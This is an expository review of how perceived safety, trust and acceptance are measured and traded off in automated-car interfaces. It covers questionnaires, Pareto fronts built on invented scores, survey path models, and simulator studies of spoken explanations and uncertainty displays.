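# Perceived safety, trust and acceptance as separate goals in automated-driving interfaces

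## What the three ratings measure, and how designs are compared on all of them

An automated-driving interface is the set of displays, lights, sounds and spoken messages that inform people of what an automated car has detected and what it will do next. A passenger might see a line on the windshield along the car's planned path or a coloured mark on a pedestrian, or hear a voice give the reason for a sudden stop. All such information, whether spoken, written or drawn, is called explanation. Overlays are graphics that cover part of the passenger's view of the road, usually on the windshield.

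Carmakers and researchers develop these interfaces partly because many people doubt that a car can drive itself reliably. They hope that passengers who can see what the car has detected will feel safe, trust the car and accept it. Researchers measure all three with rating scales that people fill in after a ride, often a simulated one. If the display that makes passengers feel safest also makes them trust the car most and is the one they would most like to have, one rating is enough to pick a design. If different displays score highest, somebody has to decide which of the three ratings matters most, and researchers who collected only one won't know that there is a decision to make.

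*OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) used a typical set of questions, with most of the wording taken from older questionnaires. Participants watched short simulated rides in an automated car with graphics on the windshield and rated each design on the scales below, as well as on how appealing it looked.

| Rating | What participants answer | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | Four word pairs: anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm, unsafe–safe, timid–confident | −3 to +3 |
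| Trust | "I trust the system"; "I can rely on the system" | 1 to 5 |
| Acceptance | Whether the graphics are useful, and whether they are satisfying | Degree of agreement, the two answers combined |
| Predictability | Whether the system's state was clear, whether events were understandable, whether the system reacts unpredictably, whether its next action is hard to identify | 1 to 5, with the last two reversed |
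| Cognitive load | How much mental and perceptual activity the ride required | 1 to 20, lower is better |

The three main ratings assess different things. Participants describe their own state when they rate perceived safety, judge the car's driving system when they rate trust, and judge the graphics when they rate acceptance. A passenger could, without contradiction, admire the graphics, doubt the driving system and feel relaxed because the road was empty.

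### Perceived safety, and the part of it that is calm

The four word pairs come from research on people outside the car. In *Efficient Paradigm to Measure Street-Crossing Onset Time of Pedestrians in Video-Based Interactions* (Faas and colleagues, 2020), 34 pedestrians in California watched real-life videos of an approaching car on two large screens. Each participant stood on a "sidewalk" marked on the laboratory floor and stepped off it when they felt safe to cross. In some videos the car appeared to have no driver, and it had either no signal lights, steady lights showing that it was in automated mode, or the steady lights plus a slowly flashing one that came on as it braked. The experimenters had explained the lights beforehand.

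Average perceived safety was −0.43 without lights, 0.31 with the steady lights and 1.17 with the flashing light added. The driverless car stopped in every video, and outside observers had checked that the driving looked the same throughout, so the lights alone raised the rating by 1.6 points on a scale that spans six. Perceived safety is therefore different from actual safety, and a change in one is not evidence of a change in the other. In this experiment the higher ratings were more accurate, because the car did always stop. The same light would probably reassure people just as well on a car that sometimes failed to stop, at least until they found out about the failures.

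The rating also cannot replace observing what people do. Participants felt safer with the steady lights than with no lights, but they did not step off measurably sooner (7.46 seconds after the car began to yield, compared with 7.86 with no lights). Only the flashing light clearly changed behaviour, with participants stepping off after 6.74 seconds.

Faas and colleagues adapted their word pairs from a questionnaire about robots that Bartneck, Croft and Kulic published in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (2009). According to the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), the robot version measures perceived safety with three pairs: anxious–relaxed, agitated–calm and quiescent–surprised. None of them includes the word "safe". The pedestrian version keeps the first two pairs, drops the third, and adds unsafe–safe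 and timid–confident.

Half of the scale describes calm, so it partly measures comfort, meaning ease of mind during the ride. Physical ride comfort, which depends on things like jerky braking, is separate, although a jerky ride can make people anxious. Suppose one passenger answers +2 on the two calm pairs and 0 on the other two, while another answers 0 on the calm pairs and +2 on unsafe–safe and timid–confident. Both receive a score of +1, although the first is at ease without being convinced that the car is safe, and the second is convinced but not at ease.

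Among the pedestrians, the four answers varied closely together. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as the answers to a set of items become more strongly correlated, was between 0.90 and 0.96. That is a good reason to average the answers in a street-crossing study, but a weaker one inside a car. A pedestrian chooses when to step into the road, whereas a passenger has given that choice to the car. A high alpha for one set of signals also does not guarantee that a new kind of display, such as a soothing voice, will change all four answers equally. Some researchers measure the feelings separately for this reason or a similar one. In *A Transparency Paradox*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) measured perceived safety, anxiety and the urge to take control of the car as separate outcomes. They expected the first two to be connected, and measuring them separately makes it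 possible to test that.

Researchers have tried to measure perceived safety from people's faces instead of questionnaires. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which the car drove calmly or dynamically and stopped at a stop sign with or without a pedestrian crossing. Participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they were from moment to moment while a camera recorded their faces. The emotion-recognition software did not detect when they felt unsafe. The knob is still self-report, but it records how comfort changes during the ride, whereas a questionnaire at the end combines a bad moment at a crossing and several uneventful minutes into a single number.

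### Trust, and whether the car deserves it

The two trust items belong to a 19-item questionnaire by the human-factors researcher Moritz Körber, which HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) prints in full. The other items cover related matters, such as the system's reliability, its developers' trustworthiness and the respondent's past use of similar systems. Four of them make up the predictability rating, which measures how well people feel they can understand the car and foresee its actions. People can find a car predictable without trusting it, for example if it brakes too late at every junction.

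Körber defines trust as an attitude of willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of an automated system". Expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database judged that the final items do not capture that definition, and gave the questionnaire credit on eight of their thirteen criteria. One of the two short items, "I trust the system", leaves each respondent to decide what trust is, and someone who watches a simulated ride on a home computer is not vulnerable to the car. Still, in a driving-simulator study, the questionnaire's trust ratings predicted how much people relied on the automation and how they monitored it.

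Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It places them in a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. People may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too much time or effort. They may presumably also rely on a system they distrust if they have no other way home.

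For safety, trust needs to match what the automation can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In an example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

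A trust rating alone cannot show calibration. An average of 4.1 out of 5 would be appropriate for a car that copes with nearly everything but too high for one that overlooks cyclists. To tell whether trust is calibrated, a researcher has to vary what the car can do and see whether trust changes with it. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely people's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If people gave 4.1 to a very capable car and 4.0 to a much worse one, resolution would be poor. They also describe specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function. A passenger may have good reason to trust a car on a motorway but not at a roundabout, and two items about "the system" cannot record that difference.

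Experience helps people calibrate their trust, and Kraus, Payre and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it by the range of situations a person has encountered as well as by distance travelled. On that view, a single short ride gives people little basis for calibration. Perceived safety can also be too high, since a driver who feels too safe may stop paying attention. Researchers who try to maximise trust and perceived safety are therefore not aiming for calibrated trust, unless the car deserves the highest ratings.

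### Acceptance

Acceptance is the least consistently defined of the three goals. Some studies define it as judging a system useful and satisfying, and others as intending to use it. A person can easily do one without the other. A commuter may find a windshield display useful but not want to ride in the car, or may intend to take a robotaxi because it is cheap, even though its display is irritating.

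The items on usefulness and satisfaction go back to Van der Laan, Heino and de Waard (1997), in *A simple procedure for the assessment of acceptance of advanced transport telematics* ("telematics" means electronic information and communication systems for transport). Their scale has nine five-point items, which give one score for usefulness and another for satisfaction. They had used it in six studies and found it reliable and sensitive to differences of opinion between groups of drivers. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2021), in *Method-oriented systematic review on the simple scale for acceptance measurement*, reviewed 128 articles that had used the scale, with 6,058 participants, and noted that its use was growing although nobody had analysed it thoroughly.

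Jansen and colleagues reduced the nine items to two, one for usefulness and one for satisfaction, and merged the answers into one score. The shorter questionnaire clearly helps when people must rate one design after another, but the merged score can make very different opinions look alike. On a seven-point scale, a display that scores 7 for usefulness and 3 for satisfaction has the same average as one that scores 5 for both, though a designer would want to respond to the two results quite differently.

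### Mental effort and the driver's role

Cognitive load is the mental effort a person reports needing to follow the interface. The question in the table comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a widely used workload questionnaire. Load matters to designers because most ways of informing passengers involve showing them more. Jansen and colleagues use additional graphics as their example of a conflict between goals, since these might make passengers feel safer but also demand more effort.

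How much effort and trust matter depends on what the person in the car still has to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, with none, to Level 5. Four of its levels are relevant to interfaces of this kind:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road at all times.
- Level 3 (conditional automation): the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request.
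- Level 4 (high automation): the car needs no driver within the area or conditions for which its makers designed it.
- Level 5 (full automation): the car needs no driver anywhere.

Jansen and colleagues simulated a Level 4 car, although they call that level "conditional" in their introduction. The level of automation affects every rating, so a result from one level is weak evidence about another. A Level 2 driver who trusts the car too much may react too late, whereas a Level 4 passenger does not need to react, and trust mainly affects whether they get in and how pleasant the journey is. Similarly, a display of the car's uncertainty can prompt a Level 3 driver to get ready to steer, but a Level 4 passenger cannot act on the information and may find it interesting or only worrying.

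### Comparing designs without choosing a favourite goal

Comparing several designs on several ratings requires a method, which the example below illustrates. The five displays resemble ones that researchers have tested, but the scores are made up. The path is always a line on the road ahead, and "everything shown" adds coloured marks on all the objects the car has detected.

| Design (invented scores) | Perceived safety, −3 to +3 | Trust, 1 to 5 | Acceptance, 1 to 7 |
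|---|---|---|---|
| A: no overlay | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| B: the car's own path | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| C: own path and other road users' paths | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| D: everything shown | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| E: the car's uncertainty shown | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |

Passengers feel safest with C, trust the car most with B and accept E most. A, which has no overlay, ranks second on perceived safety, ahead of B, but last on trust and acceptance. A study that measured only perceived safety would have missed A's low rank on the other two ratings.

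One design dominates another if it rates at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the ratings on *m* goals, with higher always better, design *x* dominates design *y* when *f*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *f*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i* and *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *f*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one *i*. C dominates A because it scores higher on perceived safety (1.9 against 1.6), trust (3.9 against 3.2) and acceptance (5.0 against 4.0). B, C and E each dominate D. Someone who cares only about these three ratings has no reason to choose A or D, whichever rating matters most to them.

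B, C and E remain. No design in the table dominates any of them, and together they form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from one design on the front to another always worsens at least one rating. Replacing C with B raises trust by 0.2 points and acceptance by 0.4, but lowers perceived safety by 0.5. Replacing B with E raises acceptance by another 0.2, but lowers trust by 0.1 and perceived safety by a further 0.5. The second change looks like a poor trade, but E still belongs on the front. The front includes only designs that have been tested, so a sixth display might beat all three. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation searches for such displays by using the ratings collected so far to pick the next design to test.

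Under the definition's "equals or beats" wording, one design can dominate another even if they tie on some ratings. For example, B would dominate a further display with scores of 1.4, 4.1 and 5.0, because B ties with it on perceived safety and trust and beats it on acceptance. Jansen and colleagues at one point describe the front more loosely, as the designs for which no other design is better on all goals at once. By that wording, the extra display would stay on the front, although nobody would have a reason to prefer it to B.

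### What happens when goals get weights

A car can usually start up with only one display, so someone has to choose one design from the front. A common method is to combine the ratings into one score. Since the scales differ in length, the ratings must first be converted to a common range. Jansen and colleagues converted all of theirs to run from −1 to +1, and reversed cognitive load so that a higher value meant less effort. In the invented example, perceived safety is divided by 3, trust becomes (trust − 3) / 2, and acceptance becomes (acceptance − 4) / 3. The last two columns give the average of the three converted ratings, first with equal weights and then with perceived safety counted twice.

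| Design (invented scores) | Safety | Trust | Acceptance | Equal weights | Safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.47 | **0.49** | 0.49 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 | **0.51** |
| D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

With equal weights B wins, but with a double weight on perceived safety C wins on the same ratings. C overtakes B as soon as perceived safety counts 1.4 times as much as each of the other goals. E overtakes B only when acceptance counts more than 3.25 times as much as each of the others. The margins between B and C are very small, even before allowing for chance in the ratings.

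Equal weights still involve a choice about how much each rating counts. After the conversion, one point of trust counts as 0.5 and one point of perceived safety as only 0.33, because the trust scale is shorter. One point of trust therefore counts as much as one and a half points of perceived safety. Nothing about passengers justifies this ratio, which results from the number of response options in the questionnaires. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on which design scores higher on each goal, and the conversion doesn't change that order.

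### What happens when a goal is missing

Leaving out a goal is more drastic than giving it a small weight, because it can remove a design from the front. In the example, B scores 1.4 for perceived safety and 4.1 for trust, while E scores 0.9 and 4.0. If the researchers had not asked about acceptance, B would have dominated E, and the display that passengers accepted most would have dropped off the front. If they had left out perceived safety instead, C would have dropped off, because B beats it on trust and acceptance. Without the trust rating, all three would have stayed.

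Measuring one more goal in the questionnaire can bring a rejected design back. Design A has no overlay, so passengers have no graphics to follow and might well report the lowest cognitive load with it. If they did, no other design would equal or beat A on every goal, and A would return to the front beside B, C and E.

Adding more ratings does not help either, because it makes a place on the Pareto front a weaker recommendation. A design that does best on even one rating cannot be dominated, however badly it does on the others. Few designs can do that with two ratings, but it is much easier with the six that Jansen and colleagues used in their search procedure.

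## Survey studies: one attitude or three?

In the invented example, a different display came first on each rating, which could not happen if the three ratings always rose and fell together. The best evidence that they do comes from surveys, where people who give a high score on one rating usually give high scores on the others.

### The case for a single attitude

Someone who believes that automated cars drive well has a reason to feel safe in one, rely on it and want to use it. The questionnaires on perceived safety, trust and acceptance may therefore measure a single opinion, with the differences between a person's scores mostly due to chance. Some researchers who study shared automated vehicles call this opinion the general acceptance factor. In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker tested this idea against the alternative that trust, utility and social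 comfort are distinct but correlated predictors of acceptance. *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* treats the correlations among the most important predictors as support for a single factor.

Such correlations can be very strong. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) covers 17 countries and predicts people's intention to use an automated vehicle from how useful, easy to use and enjoyable they expect it to be, whether people around them approve, and whether they have the means to use it. These five answers accounted for 82.7% of the variation in intention, a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and reported intentions. None of the five was about trust or perceived safety, so adding ratings of those two could not improve the prediction much.

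The concepts also overlap in the questionnaires. *Wait or cross* (2026), on pedestrians who cross between automated trucks driving in convoy, includes a factor called "trust in the safety of automated trucks". In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues acknowledge that respondents probably attach a similar meaning to perceived safety and trust. Some of the similarity between ratings may also come from answering habits, since a person who tends to tick "agree" will do so throughout the questionnaire.

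A meta-analysis by Gopinath and Narayanamurthy combined 65 studies with 37,076 participants and found both trust and safety among the critical predictors of intention to use automated vehicles. This result doesn't show whether trust and safety are separate attitudes, because two measurements of the same attitude could also both predict intention.

### How path models work

To separate these possibilities, researchers use path models, also called structural equation models. They group questionnaire items into factors, so that three questions about trust, for example, become one trust factor. They then draw arrows between the factors to show what they think influences what. Software estimates the strength of each arrow from the correlations in the answers.

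An arrow of 0.5 from trust to use means that, among people who are equal on every other factor with an arrow to use, those who are one standard deviation higher on trust are, on average, half a standard deviation higher on use. The indirect effect along a chain of arrows is the product of their values, so two arrows of 0.5 in a row give an indirect effect of 0.25.

The arrows come from theory. The Technology Acceptance Model, which information-systems researchers developed for workplace software, predicts people's intention to use a technology from how useful and how easy to use they find it. Ghazizadeh, Lee and Boyle extended it in 2012 to the Automation Acceptance Model, which adds trust and the automation's compatibility with the user's task. The extended model doesn't include perceived safety as a separate factor, so researchers who study cars have had to decide where to put it.

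Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles*, gave 300 students a ride in a Level 3 car. Usefulness, trust and perceived safety each predicted the students' intention to use fully self-driving vehicles and their willingness to ride in the test car again. The model, which also included ease of use, accounted for 55% of the variation in intention and 40% in willingness to ride again. Trust and perceived safety each improved the prediction when the other was already in the model. This is weak evidence that they differ, because two imperfect measurements of one attitude can do the same.

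Nordhoff and colleagues surveyed people who already drove Level 2 cars, many of them Teslas and Toyotas. They kept 1,137 responses, and roughly 600 to 650 people answered each question about attitudes. Perceived safety strongly predicted trust (0.69), and trust predicted how often people used the automation (0.21). The direct effect of perceived safety on use was close to zero (−0.07). In this model, feeling safe increases use only by increasing trust, with an indirect effect of 0.69 × 0.21, or about 0.14.

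In an earlier version of the model, with only trust and perceived safety as predictors, the path coefficient from trust to use was 0.69. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers added the expected benefits of automation, the driver's engagement and activities unrelated to driving, but both versions accounted for 41.3% of the variation in use. One would expect this if trust and the added factors all partly reflect a general liking for the automation.

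### Signs that trust and perceived safety differ

The same team later reanalysed 628 responses from this survey in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers…* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2023). Their model included both trust and perceived safety, with no directional path between them. The two had a correlation of 0.48, so they were far from interchangeable. Differences in one account for only about 23% of the variation in the other, although measurement error lowers this figure.

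They also estimated how each rating related to drivers' characteristics and their opinions of the car's performance. If trust and perceived safety were one attitude, the two columns below should be similar.

| Predictor | Arrow to trust | Arrow to perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism (a tendency to be nervous) | −0.18 | −0.41 |
| Being male | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.24 |
| Distance driven | 0.13 | 0.00 (not significant) |
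| Car accelerates and brakes smoothly | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Car detects lane markings | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Car detects the car ahead | 0.12 | −0.01 (not significant) |

Nervous people felt less safe, but their trust was only slightly lower. The car's ability to detect things had more to do with trust. This pattern makes sense if perceived safety is partly about the person's own calm and trust is more about the machine. The estimates are rough, however. This larger model scored 0.83 on a standard index of fit, below the researchers' own threshold of 0.90. The drivers also judged the car's performance themselves, so a driver who already trusted the car may have rated its sensors generously.

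The path model in this study also magnified a small difference between trust and perceived safety. Their raw correlations with use were nearly the same (0.36 for trust and 0.34 for perceived safety). An ordinary regression calculated from those correlations would give coefficients of 0.26 for trust and 0.22 for perceived safety. The path model, which corrects for measurement error and includes other factors, gave 0.44 and 0.02. When the researchers added the predictors in the table, the estimate for perceived safety rose to 0.24 but was still too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These numbers do not justify concluding that perceived safety has no effect on use.

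In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), perceived safety predicted pedestrians' attitude to crossing near automated vehicles more strongly than trust did (0.54 against 0.21). It also predicted how much control they felt they had over crossing (0.36), whereas trust did not (0.05). Pedestrians and Level 2 drivers face very different decisions, so the same feeling is unlikely to matter equally for both.

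### Which way the arrow points

Researchers disagree about whether trust makes people feel safe or feeling safe makes them trust. *Wait or cross* models trust as affecting perceived risk, which is roughly the opposite of perceived safety. *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* (2024), a survey of 392 vehicle owners in 11 Chinese cities, models perceived safety as affecting trust, on the grounds that relaxed and comfortable people will trust the technology more. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI in Autonomous Vehicles*, planned two studies on the assumption that explanations increase trust, which then increases perceived safety and the intention to adopt the car.

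| Study | People | Arrow between trust and perceived safety |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 300 students after a ride | Trust → perceived safety |
| Nordhoff and colleagues, 2021 | 1,137 responses from a survey of Level 2 drivers | Perceived safety → trust (0.69) |
| Nordhoff and colleagues, 2023 | 628 responses from the same survey | None |
| *Promoting Sustainable Transportation* | 392 vehicle owners | Perceived safety → trust |
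| *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* | Pedestrians | None |
| *Wait or cross* | Pedestrians | Trust → perceived risk (−0.17) |
| Yang and colleagues | Planned experiments | Trust → perceived safety |

Most of these data are cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered all the questions at about the same time, so they cannot show whether perceived safety influences trust or trust influences perceived safety. In a model with only two factors, the standardised strength of the arrow between them is simply their correlation. If trust and perceived safety correlate at 0.69, the arrow has a strength of 0.69 whichever way it points, and both models fit the answers equally well.

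Measuring a third factor doesn't necessarily show which factor affects which. If perceived safety affects trust with strength *a*, and trust affects use with strength *b*, the correlation between perceived safety and use should be *a* × *b*. The expected correlation is the same if trust instead affects both perceived safety, with strength *a*, and use, with strength *b*. In the first case, a display that calms passengers would lead them to use the automation more, but in the second it would do so only if it also raised trust. Survey answers could be identical in both cases, and also if enthusiasm for new technology raised all three factors.

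Nordhoff and colleagues say that their data cannot prove which rating influences the other. They recommend following people over time and varying how well the automation performs. But in the same article they also suggest increasing perceived safety to promote trust, which works only if perceived safety influences trust, as they modeled it.

### Differences between people and differences between designs

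Even if the causal arrow were correct and the correlation very high, a designer could not conclude that the goals are interchangeable. Suppose two people each rate two displays, A and B, with higher numbers being better.

| Invented ratings | Perceived safety | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, display A | 2 | 3 |
| Person 1, display B | 3 | 2 |
| Person 2, display A | 5 | 6 |
| Person 2, display B | 6 | 5 |

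The correlation over all four rows is 0.8, which most researchers would consider high. Yet both people trust the car more with A and feel safer with B, so a designer who measured only trust would choose A, the display that makes both people feel less safe.

The correlation is high because person 2 gives higher ratings than person 1 for everything. Both columns average 4. Multiplying each row's two distances from that average and adding the results gives 8, and the squared distances in each column add up to 10, so the correlation is 8/10. The 8 is the sum of +9 from the difference between the two people and −1 from the difference between the displays. Within each person, the correlation between perceived safety and trust is −1.

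If person 2 had given ratings three points higher throughout, the overall correlation would have risen to about 0.95, but each person would still have rated different displays higher on different measures. Designers can rarely choose their passengers, so the differences between people that produce these high correlations do little to help them choose a display.

Surveys usually make the problem worse because each respondent rates only one car. If both people in the example owned a car with display A, their ratings would be (2, 3) and (5, 6), and the correlation would be 1. Their answers would give no sign that display B reverses the order. Real owners drive different cars, but it is hard to tell from a survey whether someone feels unsafe because they are nervous by nature or because their car brakes harshly.

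One comparison in the 2021 survey does hold the person roughly constant. Drivers trusted their car more to maintain its speed and distance (mean agreement 4.41 out of 5) than to stay in the centre of the lane (3.89). The survey measured perceived safety only for the car as a whole, so it cannot show whether perceived safety also differed between the two functions.

### Changing something and seeing which ratings move

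The ride in Xu and colleagues' study increased students' trust, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, but not their intention to use self-driving vehicles, even though trust predicted intention when the researchers compared students with each other. The questions about intention concerned fully self-driving vehicles rather than the car the students had just ridden in, which may explain part of the difference.

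A randomised experiment outside driving gives a clearer example. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant embedded in a page of the site. The assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output. Displaying three functions convinced people that the assistant could do more, but it had no reliable effect on perceived intelligence or trust, even though people who thought the assistant could do more tended to find it more intelligent, and people who found it more intelligent trusted it more. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of the ratings.

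The experiment may have missed small effects, since an effect shrinks with each step in the causal chain. Still, a designer relying on the correlations would have expected a benefit that the experiment did not find.

Designers therefore need experiments that vary the interface and measure perceived safety, trust and acceptance for each version. With random assignment, they can see how a display affects each rating without knowing whether trust causes perceived safety or the reverse. Having every participant try every version also helps, because a generally trusting person then raises the scores of all versions equally.

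*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and car. Each of the 24 participants drove four simulated trials with each method. In every trial, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. After each trial, participants rated separately how safe they had felt and how much they had trusted the car. A driver who found it easy to take over might well feel safe in a car they had good reason not to trust.

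## Spoken reasons and uncertainty displays for drivers who may have to take over

Several early experiments on explanations tested drivers who still had to steer or be ready to take over, so researchers could measure how well people drove as well as how they felt. In two of the best-known experiments, from 2013 and 2014, information that improved people's driving also made them more anxious or lowered their trust.

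### Four ways to announce that the car is braking

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students sat in half of a Ford Mustang, facing three large screens, and drove a simulated 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. They did the driving themselves, but the car braked automatically when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. About a second before it braked, three of the four groups of 16 students heard a spoken message. One group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). The fourth group heard nothing.

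After the drive, students rated from 1 to 10 how well the words "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" described their feelings. The simulator recorded how often they drifted over the edge of the road.

| Message | Road-edge excursions | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Between the extremes, much as with "why" alone | Between the extremes |
| How | 2.81 (worst) | Between the extremes |
| Why | Between the extremes, much as with no message | 11.75 (best) |
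| How and why | 1.06 (best) | 15.57 (worst) |

Students liked the short reason best, but those who heard the full message drove most safely. Those told only that the car was braking drove worst.

The figures for feelings make sense as plain sums of the three ratings, which would put the average rating per word at about 5.2 for the full message and 3.9 for the reason alone. Koo and colleagues write that they averaged the ratings and reversed them, so that a higher score meant a better mood. But an average of ratings from 1 to 10 cannot be 15.57, and the group with the worst mood has the higher score.

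The evidence is also weaker than the article suggests. For the effect on feelings, the article reports a p-value below 0.001, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02. Comparing the best and worst groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which most researchers would not count as a reliable difference. The effect on road-edge excursions has a p-value of about 0.01. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the study tested six driving measures and the other five, which included collisions and missed stop signs, showed no significant effect.

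Students also rated how well "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. Koo and colleagues call the combined score "machine acceptance" in one place and treat it as trust in another. It averaged 24.32 out of 40 in the two groups that heard a reason and 21.35 in the two that did not, but one of the groups that heard a reason felt worst. If the researchers had asked only about the car, they would have concluded that giving reasons was good and missed the anxiety.

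They attribute the anxiety to overload, because students who heard the full message had to think about the car and the obstacle at once. However, they did not measure cognitive load, and the full message differed from the others in length as well as content. Its seven words take nearly three seconds at an ordinary speaking rate, so students probably heard "obstacle" after the car had started to brake. "Obstacle ahead" would have been almost over when the braking began. Testing a message with the reason first, such as "Obstacle ahead, braking", would help to show whether the amount of information or its order caused the anxiety.

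The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes a later simulator experiment. The car either explained its plan before reacting to an event such as a swerving vehicle, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked the driver for permission. Explanations increased trust only when they came before the car acted.

Koo and colleagues suggest that students drove poorly with "Car is braking" because the message made them feel that the car was in charge. They may then have paid less attention to steering, although the car never steered. This is also a guess, but it would explain why a message about braking affected how well they stayed on the road.

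A full explanation can also change how drivers respond to a voice assistant that makes mistakes. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* tested assistants in a Level 3 car that gave correct information every time or 67% of the time. Drivers who received information only on request complied with fewer takeover requests when the assistant was unreliable. When the assistant explained what was happening and why without being asked, its accuracy made no difference to compliance. Rated trust did not change in either case. Complying with an unnecessary request usually does little harm, so the full explanation may have been the safer option, even though drivers did not adjust their behaviour to the assistant's accuracy.

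### Displaying the car's own uncertainty

A car can also warn the driver that it may be unable to cope. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested this in a simulator with a highly automated car. In unclear situations, a simplified uncertain face appeared on the dashboard for one group of drivers but not the other. Everyone drove with both reliable and less reliable automation while doing other tasks.

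When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, the number of seconds until a crash if nobody changes speed or direction. They also had better situation awareness, meaning they knew more about what was happening around them, and better understood that the automation could fail. Yet they rated the automation higher for trust and acceptance than the other group.

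In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues published *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*. Their display had seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than a control group, but trusted the automation less. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, cite both experiments as evidence that displaying uncertainty can raise or lower trust.

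An experiment by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), reported in *Automation Transparency*, helps to explain the disagreement. A simulated Level 3 car drove 34 people along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group had a dashboard display with an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the other group had no such display. Several times during the drive, the experimenter asked participants to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the car to drive safely.

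Trust fell as the fog thickened, but only among people who had the heartbeat display. The others could see the fog too, but their trust ratings did not change with it, perhaps because they did not know that fog interferes with a car's sensors or did not think of it while busy with the tablet.

Near the end of the drive, a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, and the car asked the driver to take over about 220 metres, or seven seconds, before a crash. Drivers with the heartbeat display had an average minimum time to collision of 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for the others. They also swerved less sharply. They did not react measurably sooner (2.09 seconds against 2.36, a difference that could be due to chance), so the benefit probably came from knowing where the surrounding traffic was when they took the wheel. In an earlier test, when the simulation froze without warning, they had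 answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

| Study | Display | Rated trust with the display | Taking over | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beller and colleagues | Uncertain face in unclear situations | Higher | More time to collision | Everyone had other tasks |
| Helldin and colleagues | Seven bars | Lower | Faster | Drivers could spend longer on them |
| Kunze and colleagues | Heartbeat from 50 to 140 | Rose and fell with visibility | Larger safety margin, similar reaction time | Drivers completed fewer |

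Drivers who had the heartbeat reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear air. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, and they disliked having to check it for changes. Kunze and colleagues recommend displays that people can notice without looking straight at them. Other researchers have moved the information closer to the driver's view of the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024), for example, tested a head-up display with 215 people who watched videos in a simulator while remaining ready to take over.

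Kunze and colleagues had also worried that reminders of the car's fallibility would make people uneasy, but they found no sign of this in people's heart rates or frustration ratings. Neither measures anxiety directly, but the result suggests a display can lower trust without making the ride unpleasant.

### Why trust rose in one experiment and fell in the other

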